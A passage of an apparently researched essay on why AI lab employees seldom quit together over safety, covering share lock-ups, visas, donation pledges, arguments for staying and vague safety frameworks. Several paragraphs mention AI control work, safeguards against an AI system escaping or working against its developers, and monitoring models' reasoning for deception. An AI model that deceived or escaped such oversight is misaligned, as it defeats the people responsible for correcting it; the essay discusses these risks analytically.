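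Each of Anthropic's seven founders sold 3.4 million shares in the offering for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Other staff had to wait for most of their money. The table gives the release dates from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Releases from 15 December onwards include shares that belong to investors.

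| Date | Shares that holders may sell |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | Up to 315 million, held by current and former staff and by officers and directors other than the founders |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the annual results | 1.7 billion |
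| Rest of the year | The remainder, in batches after each set of results |

The first-day limit was 10% of the staff group's combined locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Staff at xAI face a similar wait because the lab's owner, SpaceX, which listed in June, is releasing shares in stages until mid-2027 (The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*).

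Former employees were eligible to sell on the first day alongside current ones, so the lock-up doesn't directly punish leaving. But for about a year it ties the savings of thousands of people to the share price, which has swung widely. The first trade was at $111.50, the shares closed at $81.91 five days later, and by 4 December Fortune reported them about 45% above the offer price. At that level the unvested units were worth about $23 million per employee. Employees at the chip maker Cerebras who kept their shares had already lost money when the price fell sharply in the six months after its listing, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

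A walkout by key researchers would probably lower the share price before they and their colleagues could sell, giving colleagues who might have sympathised a reason to be angry. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff protected a share sale by threatening to leave, but a similar threat at Anthropic would put the value of everyone's shares at risk.

The listing also creates a legal problem, because a plan for a mass resignation could be confidential information that moves the share price, and American law forbids employees to trade on such information. Organisers who sold shares shortly before they left might have to explain themselves to regulators. Anthropic had considered making all its staff sell through preset plans that fix the timing, amount and price in advance, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. Such plans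 would protect staff from accusations of insider trading but prevent them from selling quickly before a protest.

### Visas, non-competes and access

For most employees, shares are the most valuable thing they give up by leaving, but for some a visa matters more. A holder of an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, has at most 60 days after resigning or being fired to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Someone partway through an application for permanent residence may also have to repeat much of it with the new employer.

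This could affect many researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that roughly two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had studied elsewhere first, mostly in China and India. Some have since become citizens or permanent residents, so the share who depend on an employer for a visa is smaller.

A sympathetic non-profit could sponsor people who resign, and those already counted against the annual H-1B limit would not normally need to go through the lottery again. But the non-profit would have to offer real jobs, and it might need dozens of them within weeks. Microsoft could do that in November 2023. Its promise of a job to every OpenAI employee presumably reassured staff on visas as well as those worried about pay, and it may be one reason so few employees declined to sign the letter threatening to leave.

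British researchers in London have more secure legal status, but their contracts can keep them from joining a competitor. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind bars some of its British staff from working for rivals for up to a year after they leave, while continuing to pay them. Google said it uses such clauses selectively. California law voids almost all of these agreements, so a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic in San Francisco can change employers immediately.

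Clauses that impose a paid year away do more to prevent employees from starting a rival lab than from quitting in protest. The year is no great hardship to someone who wants to leave the industry for good, but it is a serious obstacle to a team that wants to leave together and start a company, as Anthropic's founders did, because investors would have to wait and the team's knowledge would go out of date.

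Every employee who leaves also loses inside access, which, unlike shares, money cannot replace. Some safety research requires the inner workings of unreleased models and large amounts of computing power, and few universities or charities can provide either. A researcher who leaves can still study published models, but can no longer see which tests the company skipped or argue against a launch in the meeting that approves it.

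Anthropic employees also have a formal vote. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a special class of stock for employees other than the founders, which has no financial value and carries a vote on certain limited matters. An independent trust elects a majority of the board, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees would presumably lose their vote by leaving, which gives them more reason to stay and argue than staff at other labs have. However, the vote gives employees limited power, because the founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters and employees would need them as allies.

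### People who could afford to go

If shares were the main thing keeping worried employees in place, those who are already rich should be the most willing to leave. A person with $20 million in vested shares can give up another $5 million without changing how they live. They would probably also pay more to avert a disaster than a colleague with a mortgage would, so in the inequality qB > C, wealth raises B and makes C easier to bear.

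Yet most long-serving staff stay. All seven of Anthropic's founders still work there, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) reports that about 600 early employees have more than $100 million. At OpenAI, people who joined before 2023 have been able to sell shares several times. Some of these people are plainly staying for reasons other than money.

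That doesn't prove rich employees would stay if they thought a danger was urgent. Uneasy employees may have left years ago, so the rich ones who remain are partly those who never wanted to go. Labs also give successful staff new grants as the old ones vest, so they always have some shares left to lose. Most of Anthropic's new millionaires could sell only a fraction of their shares on the first day. If money is keeping worried employees from leaving, departures should rise as the lock-ups end during 2027.

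A few employees have left despite the money at stake. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit contract, and Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares vested. Both left alone, and neither could compensate colleagues for the shares they would lose by following.

### When staying pays for charity

Many of Anthropic's early employees planned to give much of their money away, which changes what they weigh when deciding whether to leave. For most of the company's history, new staff could pledge up to half of their shares to charities, and Anthropic would match their donations three to one. The seven founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth.

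Suppose the researcher with $6 million in unvested shares had pledged half of them and the match covered them in full. By leaving, the researcher would personally lose $3 million. Charities the researcher supports, such as malaria programmes or animal welfare groups, would lose $12 million, made up of the other $3 million and the $9 million that Anthropic would have added. An employee who takes that loss seriously could feel that resigning was the selfish choice.

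How much charities will receive is uncertain. An estimate in the forum thread *akrolsmir's shortform*, made when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, assumed that a fifth of employees would give a fifth of their shares over four years. That came to $90 million a year, or $360 million a year with the three-to-one match, though another participant thought the assumptions very optimistic. Anthropic's value has since risen more than twentyfold, but Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that the company's value could collapse or its staff could spend the money on themselves.

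The argument for staying in order to donate also has two weaknesses. First, a larger donation requires a higher share price, which generally requires Anthropic to build more powerful models faster. An employee who thinks this raises the chance of catastrophe has to weigh that added risk against the good the charities would do. Second, the pledge is no reason to stay after the shares vest, because former employees can still donate them. The donations could even fund safety jobs for colleagues who leave.

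### Whether shares change beliefs

Shares might also keep employees from leaving by making them less worried about safety. An employee who would lose millions if the lab slowed down has a motive to believe that slowing down is unnecessary, and may not notice that motive. Coxon alluded to this when he told Axios' *Scoop* that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still held shares in OpenAI and so still had some financial motive of this kind.

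Research in other settings shows that a financial stake can change people's opinions, though no published experiment has measured this effect in lab staff. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues asked pairs of people to settle a lawsuit as plaintiff and defendant. When the pairs learned their roles before reading the case, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. People evidently read the same evidence differently once they knew which side would pay them.

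Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, gave randomly chosen Israelis shares from Israel and the Palestinian Authority to trade for several weeks before an election. This moved their votes towards parties that supported the peace process. The shares were worth too little for personal profit to explain the change. The researchers attributed it to greater awareness of the economic risks of conflict, so owning shares may change people's views by directing their attention as well as by rewarding a convenient belief. Employees' shareholdings at a frontier lab are thousands of times larger, and they keep them for years.

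However, many lab employees say publicly that AI could be catastrophic. Hubinger agreed with Coxon while he still worked at Anthropic, so owning shares has not stopped its staff from acknowledging the danger. Shares could more plausibly influence a less obvious judgement, such as whether one's own lab is more careful than the others. Believing that it is allows a person to take the risk seriously and keep the shares. The belief may also be correct, and the available evidence can't show whether employees hold it for that reason or because of their shares.

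One remedy would be to pay staff mainly in money that would keep its value if the lab stopped building more capable models, as a commenter on the forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* recommended. A reply suggested that labs buy back the shares that staff already own. Anthropic's employees can now sell their shares themselves as the lock-ups end. Those who sell would have less to lose from a pause, although they would still forfeit unvested shares by leaving.

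### Groups that moved for business reasons

AI researchers do leave together when somebody pays for it. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two founders of the start-up Inflection AI, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its roughly 70 employees. It paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its technology. That was more than $9 million per employee, although much of it went to compensate investors. The group moved within days, so nobody had to leave before the others.

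Mira Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, on the same day as two other research leaders. Five months later she announced Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up of about 30 people, roughly two-thirds of them from OpenAI. They included John Schulman, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024. The company raised $2 billion in 2025, which let it offer staff shares to replace those they had given up. As with Anthropic's founders, recruitment coordinated the move in the way a pledge would have to in a protest. Two of the company's co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

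Meta went furthest in compensating people for what they gave up by leaving. In the summer of 2025 it recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to staff a new laboratory. Altman said it had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Three researchers in OpenAI's Zurich office, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, moved to Meta together, and Beyer denied that they had received that much. They had also left DeepMind together for OpenAI about six months earlier. Moving as a group is evidently routine for people who work well together and have an employer that wants them all.

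OpenAI responded to Meta's offers by reviewing its pay and giving large bonuses to many of its researchers and engineers. The fifteen safety researchers who left in 2024 had no comparable effect on how the company handled safety. One reason is that Meta took people who built OpenAI's main products, and more might have followed. Another is that OpenAI could respond to Meta by raising pay, which is much easier for a company to grant than slower development.

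A safety exit could in principle work the same way. If fifty Anthropic researchers each had the company's average of $16 million in unvested restricted stock, replacing it would cost about $800 million, and more if the fifty were senior. The 600 employees with more than $100 million each have at least $60 billion between them, so once they can sell, they could cover the cost with little more than 1% of their wealth. Nobody is known to have set up a fund for this. Microsoft and Meta got working teams for their money, but a donor would be paying highly skilled engineers not to do the work they are best at. The donor would also need to believe that the lab could not replace them within a few months.

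## 2024 to 2026: disagreement over the risk and over whether leaving helps

A donor who offered to replace fifty researchers' shares would still have to find fifty who wanted to leave. Those researchers would have to believe both that AI could well cause a catastrophe and that their leaving would make one less likely. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether leaving helps. According to Fortune, Jacob Coxon described OpenAI staff as not having taken in the stakes, and Anthropic staff as aware of them but trapped in a race.

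### Surveys of AI researchers

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of frontier lab staff on the chance of a catastrophe, so the nearest substitutes are surveys of AI researchers in general. In 2024 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that more than half put at least a 10% chance on AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About 72% wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority.

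In the same group's late 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents, answers depended heavily on wording. Respondents received different versions of the extinction question, and the share who answered 10% or more ranged from 38% to 51% across versions. The median answer was 5% when the question was about AI advances in general and 10% when it named human inability to control AI as the cause. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the narrower question should have produced the lower number. Many respondents probably had no firm estimate.

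Most of the 2024 respondents were academics with no company affiliation, which makes the survey weak evidence about lab staff. Lab employees have seen stronger models, which could make them more worried, but people who thought building those models was reckless would mostly have taken other jobs. The answers are also two years old, and Alexander expects a new survey would find more concern.

### Insiders' estimates

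A few current and former employees have published their own numerical estimates of the risk. Hubinger's appears in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), and Alexander collected the others.

| Person | Estimate | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade | Leads alignment science at Anthropic |
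| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 50% that AI destroys humanity | Left Google in 2023 to warn the public |
| Paul Christiano | About 50% chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level | Left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety non-profit |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | About 80% that AI kills everyone | Left OpenAI in 2024 |
| Yann LeCun | Not worried | Runs his own AI company |

The three who left to work on the danger gave figures as high as 50% or more, while Hubinger, who stayed, gave only a lower bound of 10%. The estimates cover different events and periods, and someone who has left to campaign has more reason to state an alarming number, so the difference is weak evidence that people leave once their estimate is high enough. Hubinger sounded almost as worried as those who left. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more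 capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also confirmed publicly that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge names these two and two OpenAI employees, Jakub Pachocki and Jason Wolfe, as insiders who spoke up around the time of Coxon's resignation, and describes Coxon as in the majority. Four people out of roughly 10,000 at the two companies are too few to establish a majority view. At least two of the four work on safety, so their jobs require them to think about how things could go wrong.

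### Staff who are less worried

Many people in the field find such estimates far too high. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, counted even moderate odds of mass extinction among the most extreme views of the risk. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, thought that for at least three years AI would have no realistic way to kill everyone. Neither works at a big lab, but an employee who agreed with either would have little reason to resign.

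Others accept that there is a risk and think it worth taking. In June 2023 Daniel Eth (2023), in *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?*, listed seven reasons why worried researchers carry on:

- Their own research isn't dangerous.
- Artificial general intelligence is inevitable and will go better if they are involved.
- It is far enough away that they can keep working for now.
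- They are committed to science for its own sake.
- The benefits outweigh even a risk of extinction.
- Advancing AI reduces other global risks by more than it adds.
- Artificial general intelligence is worth having even if it does cause human extinction.

Only the second of these is about whether leaving would help. The others would keep a researcher at the lab even if quitting required no sacrifice and was effective.

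The reasons differ in how well they fit frontier lab staff. A commenter on Eth's post compared AI research to energy research, where someone developing solar panels can consistently warn about fossil fuels. That comparison defends most academics, but hardly anyone who runs a frontier lab's largest training runs. The belief that dangerous systems are far away has also become harder to hold. When Eth wrote, the leading products were chatbots, and by November 2026 AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If that belief had been the main reason staff did not leave together, joint exits should have started as that happened, and none did.

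The belief that AI reduces other risks is more durable. The software engineer Sean Goedecke says many AI researchers think humanity can survive in the long run only with the help of superintelligent AI. Someone who believes this could put the risk of extinction from AI at 10% and still think building it is prudent. Another commenter on Eth's post called researchers who would accept human extinction a significant minority. When asked for a source, he cited a few examples in Eth's essay and some Twitter accounts, which are no evidence about the labs' employees.

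### Whether managers worry more than their staff

Campaigners usually assume that lab employees want more caution than their bosses do. One forum commenter doubted this, but had little evidence beyond a couple of conversations and some departures from Google.

The history of one chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the idea some support. He joined a long written debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and in a 2017 interview he was already worried about an arms race between labs. Executives differ, though. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of labs to prevent an arms race, and recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

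More recent events suggest the opposite. Staff published "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, some weeks before their chief executives called for a slowdown. One lab employee has suggested that if executives exaggerate their fear of extinction, they do so to placate staff who are really afraid. Most lab employees have not signed or said anything, so nobody can tell whether the average employee is more or less worried than the average manager. If the earlier commenter was right, though, few employees would be likely to join an exit over safety.

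### Replaceability

*Replaceability* is how easily a lab can replace someone who leaves with someone who does the same work. A commenter on the forum post *Do you work at an AI lab?* advised lab staff against quitting, despite thinking AI was more likely than not to kill everyone. The commenter argued that a replacement would be almost as good at making AI more capable and would care far less about the danger. The commenter thought it was better to stay and be ready for a time when many lab workers would together press their bosses for a pause.

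The poster replied that the time for a pause was now, and suggested a strike or a union, because press coverage would make it awkward for a lab to fire strikers. Another participant feared that a union would put salaries ahead of preventing extinction. The commenter's advice is also a plan for joint action, but it includes no date or signal, so if every worried employee follows it, they will all wait for someone else to announce that the time has come.

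Replaceability is a much stronger argument against leaving alone than against leaving together. If a lab can replace one departing researcher with someone 90% as productive, it loses a tenth of one researcher's work. If fifty leave at once and the lab can find only ten such replacements, it loses the work of 41 people, or 0.82 per leaver.

Rivals would carry on however many people left a lab. CA23, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, predicts in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that Anthropic will probably end up with a lead of less than a month. If that is right, an exit that stopped Anthropic completely would delay any given capability by less than a month, unless it also changed what other labs or governments did. The delay could be a little longer because rivals learn from the leader's products, or shorter if some of the people who left joined those rivals.

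### Influence from inside

The best-known argument for staying at a lab comes from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to limit the harm an untrustworthy AI system could do. He developed many of the ideas with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes a hypothetical rushed lab whose leaders pay only lip service to the danger that an AI system might work against its developers. Ten employees take that danger seriously. They cannot block a launch, and they keep their jobs only as long as the company finds it easier to tolerate them than to fire them.

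Whatever they do must therefore use few resources and cause their colleagues almost no extra work. Shlegeris imagined them having about 3% of the lab's computing power. They could collect evidence of danger, do research on alignment, and install safeguards that make it harder for an AI system to escape or do damage. He thought ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially.

Several people with experience of large companies thought this too hopeful. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that almost every useful safeguard disrupts someone else's work, with the likely exception of checking afterwards what the company's own staff had used its AI systems for. He expected the ten to get around 0.3% of the computing power, which he thought was enough for some useful work, but he doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would achieve much. Another commenter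 pointed out that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its superalignment team, since that promise was for a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

OpenAI did not keep even that promise, and it dissolved the team within a year. This is the closest real case to the one Shlegeris described. His ten people would ask for less than the superalignment team did, so a company might tolerate them more easily. Employees who quietly prevented something could not tell the public, so the visible record probably understates what insiders achieve.

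Other participants described ways a lab could exclude such a group. It could keep its teams from sharing information, stop hiring people known to worry about misalignment, or give its most advanced project to a few trusted people. As AI does more of the work, that number could be very small.

Shlegeris's advice also depends on the lab. He usually discourages people from leaving a company with very few safety staff. He did not apply the argument to Anthropic, where so many people would install sensible safeguards that one more adds much less. He thought Anthropic might still be a good place to do research that other labs could use.

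### Access to the strongest models

Some safety research needs access to unreleased models, which is a reason to join a lab as well as to stay at one. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith explained his move from a large funder of AI safety work to a job at Anthropic helping to design Claude's character. He had earlier written a long report on the chance that power-seeking AI causes a catastrophe, which he had put above 10%. For him, a risk estimate like Hubinger's was compatible with joining a frontier lab.

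*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, another forum post, argues against such research at labs because a visible safety team helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. It also argues that competition can lead managers to move safety staff onto other work, and that working long hours among well-paid colleagues makes it harder to judge the company objectively. The recruiting effect is plausible, since many of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. Nobody has measured it, so it is unclear whether it outweighs what the research achieves.

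The argument from access also applies to fewer people than its popularity suggests. It may justify Hubinger's job, but it does little to justify the job of an engineer who trains larger models, and nothing to justify a salesperson's. Shlegeris suggested that labs could need fewer insiders if people outside developed and tested safeguards on the models available to them, so that the few inside would only have to install the safeguards.

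### The hope that a careful lab leads

The most important argument at Anthropic is that the most careful lab should be in the lead. Alexander defended a version of it in autumn 2026 in a LessWrong post called "Against SURA". He coined SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", to name the view that worried companies and countries must stop regardless of what their rivals do, and that worried employees should quit regardless of their role, even if their company is better than its competitors.

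Alexander's first choice is a pause that all the labs and governments agree to, and his second is a pause among the most careful labs, according to a reply quoted in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026). He expects the worldwide pause to fail, so he wants to protect a fallback he calls "Plan C". Under this plan, the careful labs build as large a lead as they can, stop together just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, use the lead to make it safe, and release it before the others catch up. He thinks mass resignations from the careful labs would ruin that plan. Decker agreed that a lab needs a lead, and some market power, to afford costly precautions. A company that sells training tools to AI labs sponsored Decker's post, although he said this had not affected his views.

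Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the same thing as a nationalist plan to win the race. In both cases, he wrote, a group decides it is the good side and speeds up so that it has time to do good later. He wanted people to act on principles that would still work if their opponents adopted them. His objection has some force for lab staff, because employees of several companies can each believe that their own company is the careful one. The argument he criticized could then keep worried people at work in all the labs at once.

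In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) conceded Alexander's strongest point, that a worldwide pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes come from the fallback. But he thought that quitting and raising the alarm, done reasonably, would probably improve the fallback's chances too, though he was unsure. He also considered it obvious that people who quit major labs while sounding a warning have an effect. The surge of attention after Coxon's resignation supports that claim, but only for publicity.

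The size of Anthropic's lead affects both the case for leaving and the case for staying. If Anthropic will be less than a month ahead, its staff cannot delay the technology much by leaving, but the lab would also have little time to spend on safety if they stayed. An employee who thinks a month is too short needs a reason to stay other than the lead.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at both OpenAI and DeepMind, proposed a middle course between racing and stopping for good. One lab would announce that it had stopped trying to make its models more capable, define the pause in its own terms, and move the affected staff to alignment and product work. It would resume if other labs did not follow. Employees who want a careful lab to lead could support a demand for such a pause, because the lab would give up only a limited part of its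 lead. Irving also argued that conditional promises are weak because they require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions, which companies seldom do.

### Why shared fear does not produce a joint exit

Of the four arguments for staying, only replaceability gets weaker as more people leave. The others get stronger.

| Reason to stay | If one person leaves | If the whole group leaves |
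|---|---|---|
| A replacement would do the same work | The lab hardly notices. | The lab can't find enough replacements. |
| Insiders can make the lab safer | It loses one of several voices. | Nobody is left to object or install safeguards. |
| Safety research needs the best models | One project stops or changes hands. | The lab's safety research stops. |
| A careful lab should lead | Its lead hardly changes. | It may lose its lead to a less careful rival. |

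In the inequality qB > C, the value of leaving comes from a useful change of course. Someone who accepts any of the last three arguments expects a larger exit to do more harm, so for them qB can be negative. A pledge that binds only when enough people sign reassures those who fear leaving alone, but people who expect the exit itself to make a catastrophe more likely would refuse to sign even if everyone else had.

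Suppose forty of the fifty researchers in the earlier example think the risk is grave, and each of the four arguments independently convinces a quarter of them. About 32% of the forty (0.75⁴) would reject all four, which leaves about 13 people willing to go. If the same ten people accepted every argument, thirty would be willing, which is still too few to stop a lab that can cope with 49 departures.

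Worried staff also disagree about which lab people should leave. Someone who wants a careful lab to lead would want staff to leave OpenAI and its best people to join Anthropic. The researchers who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 did roughly this, and did not need to coordinate. Someone who follows Shlegeris would keep at least ten safety researchers at the careless lab, and would mind less if some left Anthropic. A joint exit from Anthropic is harder to organize, because Anthropic has the most worried staff but also the most people who think it should lead.

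One Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable considers speeding up AI a downside of the job. The employee has said that quitting would probably be the right choice if large fractions of staff at other labs felt the same way, but doubts that any sizeable group there would act on the same reasoning. A trustworthy survey of staff at all the labs could change the mind of someone who reasons this way.

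When people do leave, a loss of faith in the lab often matters more than a new fear of AI, as it did for Kokotajlo. In the discussion of Shlegeris's post, another former OpenAI employee said that untrustworthy leadership was a significant reason for leaving and that bad safety policies were not. Shlegeris, who had talked to many people who thought their company was too careless, said most of them left because they disliked working there and thought their research would go better elsewhere. Another participant replied that about six people had openly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they left. Colleagues who agree about the danger may still lose faith in the lab at different times.

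### Reasoning or rationalisation

All four arguments imply that it is acceptable for well-paid people to keep their jobs. Some evidence would help show whether people believe the arguments for that reason.

One test is whether a belief is older than the financial interest. Amodei's fear of AI clearly is, since he was expressing it in 2013. It is less clear that his present strategy is. In the 2017 interview he hoped the various organisations could be made to cooperate, and he now runs one of the companies in the race, although he also asks governments to slow all of them down.

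The opinions of people without shares help test whether financial interest explains the arguments for staying. Alexander and Shlegeris work for no frontier lab and still see good reasons for some worried staff to stay, so the arguments are not merely a product of shareholdings. Buterin, Mowshowitz and Irving have no obvious stake in a lab either, and they are more sympathetic to stopping. This much disagreement among outsiders suggests that the question is hard. But they are not neutral, because many of them share friends, readers and funders with the people they are judging.

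Consistency is easier for colleagues to check. An employee who stays for the sake of safety research should be doing that research or trying to transfer to it. One who stays to influence decisions should be able to name, at least to people inside the company, a decision that changed. One who wants a careful lab to lead should be ready to leave a careless one, as some of those who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic were.

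The end of Anthropic's lock-ups in 2027 will test both the arguments for staying and the financial incentive to stay. If worried employees begin to leave once they can sell their shares, while the lab's lead and safety work stay much the same, the reasons they gave for staying will look less sincere.

The most direct test is for people to write down in advance what would change their minds. An employee who stays because Anthropic is ahead could say how small the lead would have to be for that reason to fail, and one who stays to influence decisions could say which defeat would make them stop trying. Colleagues could compare these conditions while there was still time to act on them, and might find that several of them had chosen the same one.

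## 2023 to 2026: red lines and whether any could trigger a joint exit

Colleagues may write down the same condition for leaving and still disagree about whether events have met it. Someone who leaves alone needs only to convince themselves, but a group needs a red line that everyone can see the company cross at the same moment, and each member has to know that the others have seen it.

This requirement can be strict. In the earlier example of fifty researchers, each gained by leaving only if there was more than a one-in-four chance that the other 49 would go. Suppose that after an alarming event, each researcher has a 95% chance of concluding that the lab crossed their agreed line. If they judge independently, the chance that all 49 colleagues reach that conclusion is about 8% (0.95⁴⁹), so each does better to stay. Leaving would make sense only if each researcher's chance of reaching it were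 above 97%. A lab that could not survive forty departures would be easier to threaten. A 95% chance for each researcher would then be ample, but at 60%, forty of them would almost never agree that the line had been crossed.

Sam Altman's dismissal met this requirement easily. OpenAI's whole staff read the same announcement on the same day, and nobody had to interpret it.

### What the labs promised

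A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and when the company would pause. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months of Anthropic's.

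| Company | First promise | Who judges | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: no training or release of models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards | Anthropic | February 2026: it dropped the pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. |
| OpenAI | December 2023: release only models rated "medium" risk or below after safeguards, and stop developing any rated "critical" | An internal group advises, executives decide, and the board can overrule them | April 2025: it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. |
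| Google DeepMind | May 2024: extra safeguards once a model reaches certain capability levels | Internal councils | February 2025: it wrote that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other labs adopted similar ones. |

Each company sets its own thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether a model has reached them. It can also change a threshold before a model reaches it. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard, which no longer required the company to stop certain insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it announced that it had met the standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research publicly criticised the company for weakening the standard at the last minute.

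The clauses about competitors make a breach even harder to recognise. An employee who thinks OpenAI has released a model with weak safeguards must also find out what its rivals have released and how well they protected it, then decide whether the comparison justifies the weaker safeguards. Colleagues who share the same concerns could easily disagree about whether a breach had occurred.

Anthropic made its largest revision on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its policy, which it called a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* describes the main change as a split between what Anthropic will do alone and what it recommends to the whole industry. The company now publishes safety goals, grades its own progress, and issues risk reports, which have rules for outside review. It still commits to delaying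 dangerous work while it has a significant lead over its competitors. If that lead is less than a month, as CA23 predicted, the commitment may seldom apply. By July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) was in force, so anyone using the policy to decide when to quit had to keep checking which version applied.

Anthropic said it made the change partly because its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. This is good evidence that published red lines are too vague to trigger a joint exit. Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and had all the results, yet still found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a researcher on another team would have had less information.

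The frameworks were never designed as signals for employees. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who helped the evaluation organisation METR develop the idea in 2023, describes their first goal as making companies work urgently on safeguards. A company that had promised not to train a certain model without safeguards would hurry to build them. This can work even if the threshold is vague, as long as managers believe they may have to stop.

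Outside experts had mixed views of the revision. The research organisation GovAI wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints was better than retaining commitments Anthropic would not follow in practice. But it worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account.

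No group left Anthropic over the change. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), about Jacob Coxon's resignation that September, mentioned the abandoned pledge, but he had joined Anthropic after the company dropped it. Of the events in these documents, the removal of the promise to stop was the most likely to have united Anthropic's worried staff. But they read about it in a long revised policy that gave reasons many of them probably found persuasive.

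When a lab breaks a promise to pause, its staff also have little to notice, because training continues. Keeping the promise would be more disruptive. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* says a sudden pause might provoke a staff revolt as large as the one over Altman's dismissal. One commenter suggested giving every employee a "pause role", a safety project to join if the lab stopped. Without such preparation, a pause, the clearest signal a framework could produce, would unite the employees who want to go faster.

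Some breaches would also be hidden from almost everyone. Mira Murati's testimony that Altman wrongly told her a model could skip a safety review became public only in 2026, long after employees could have resigned in response. Turner argues that any credible safety case for Google DeepMind's models would rely heavily on people monitoring the models' written reasoning for signs of deception. He says the Pentagon probably won't have staff trained to do that when it runs the models in its own classified data centres. If he is right, Google weakened an important safeguard by signing a sales contract, and employees could not check what happened next.

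### How personal lines move

Personal red lines are often no clearer than company ones. Someone who joins a lab for its safety commitments might plan to quit if it starts racing its rivals, but a company that is racing rarely says so. It hires faster, shortens a test or brings a launch forward, and each decision has a reasonable explanation.

Google's position on military work shows how far a series of such steps can go:

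- In 2014, when Google bought DeepMind, it promised that DeepMind's AI would never serve military purposes.
- In 2018, after the Maven protest, it ruled out AI for weapons but not other military work.
- In February 2025 it removed the ban on weapons from its principles.
- By February 2026, according to press reports that Turner cites, it had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "all lawful purposes" in unclassified work.
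- In April 2026 it extended similar terms to classified work.

An employee who had accepted the first four steps could see the fifth as small. Suppose someone would quit over any single decision that doubled a danger, but accepts any increase of 10%. After eight such increases the danger has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), and that person is still at work. A fixed limit on the total would prevent this, but nobody has a way to measure the total risk from AI.

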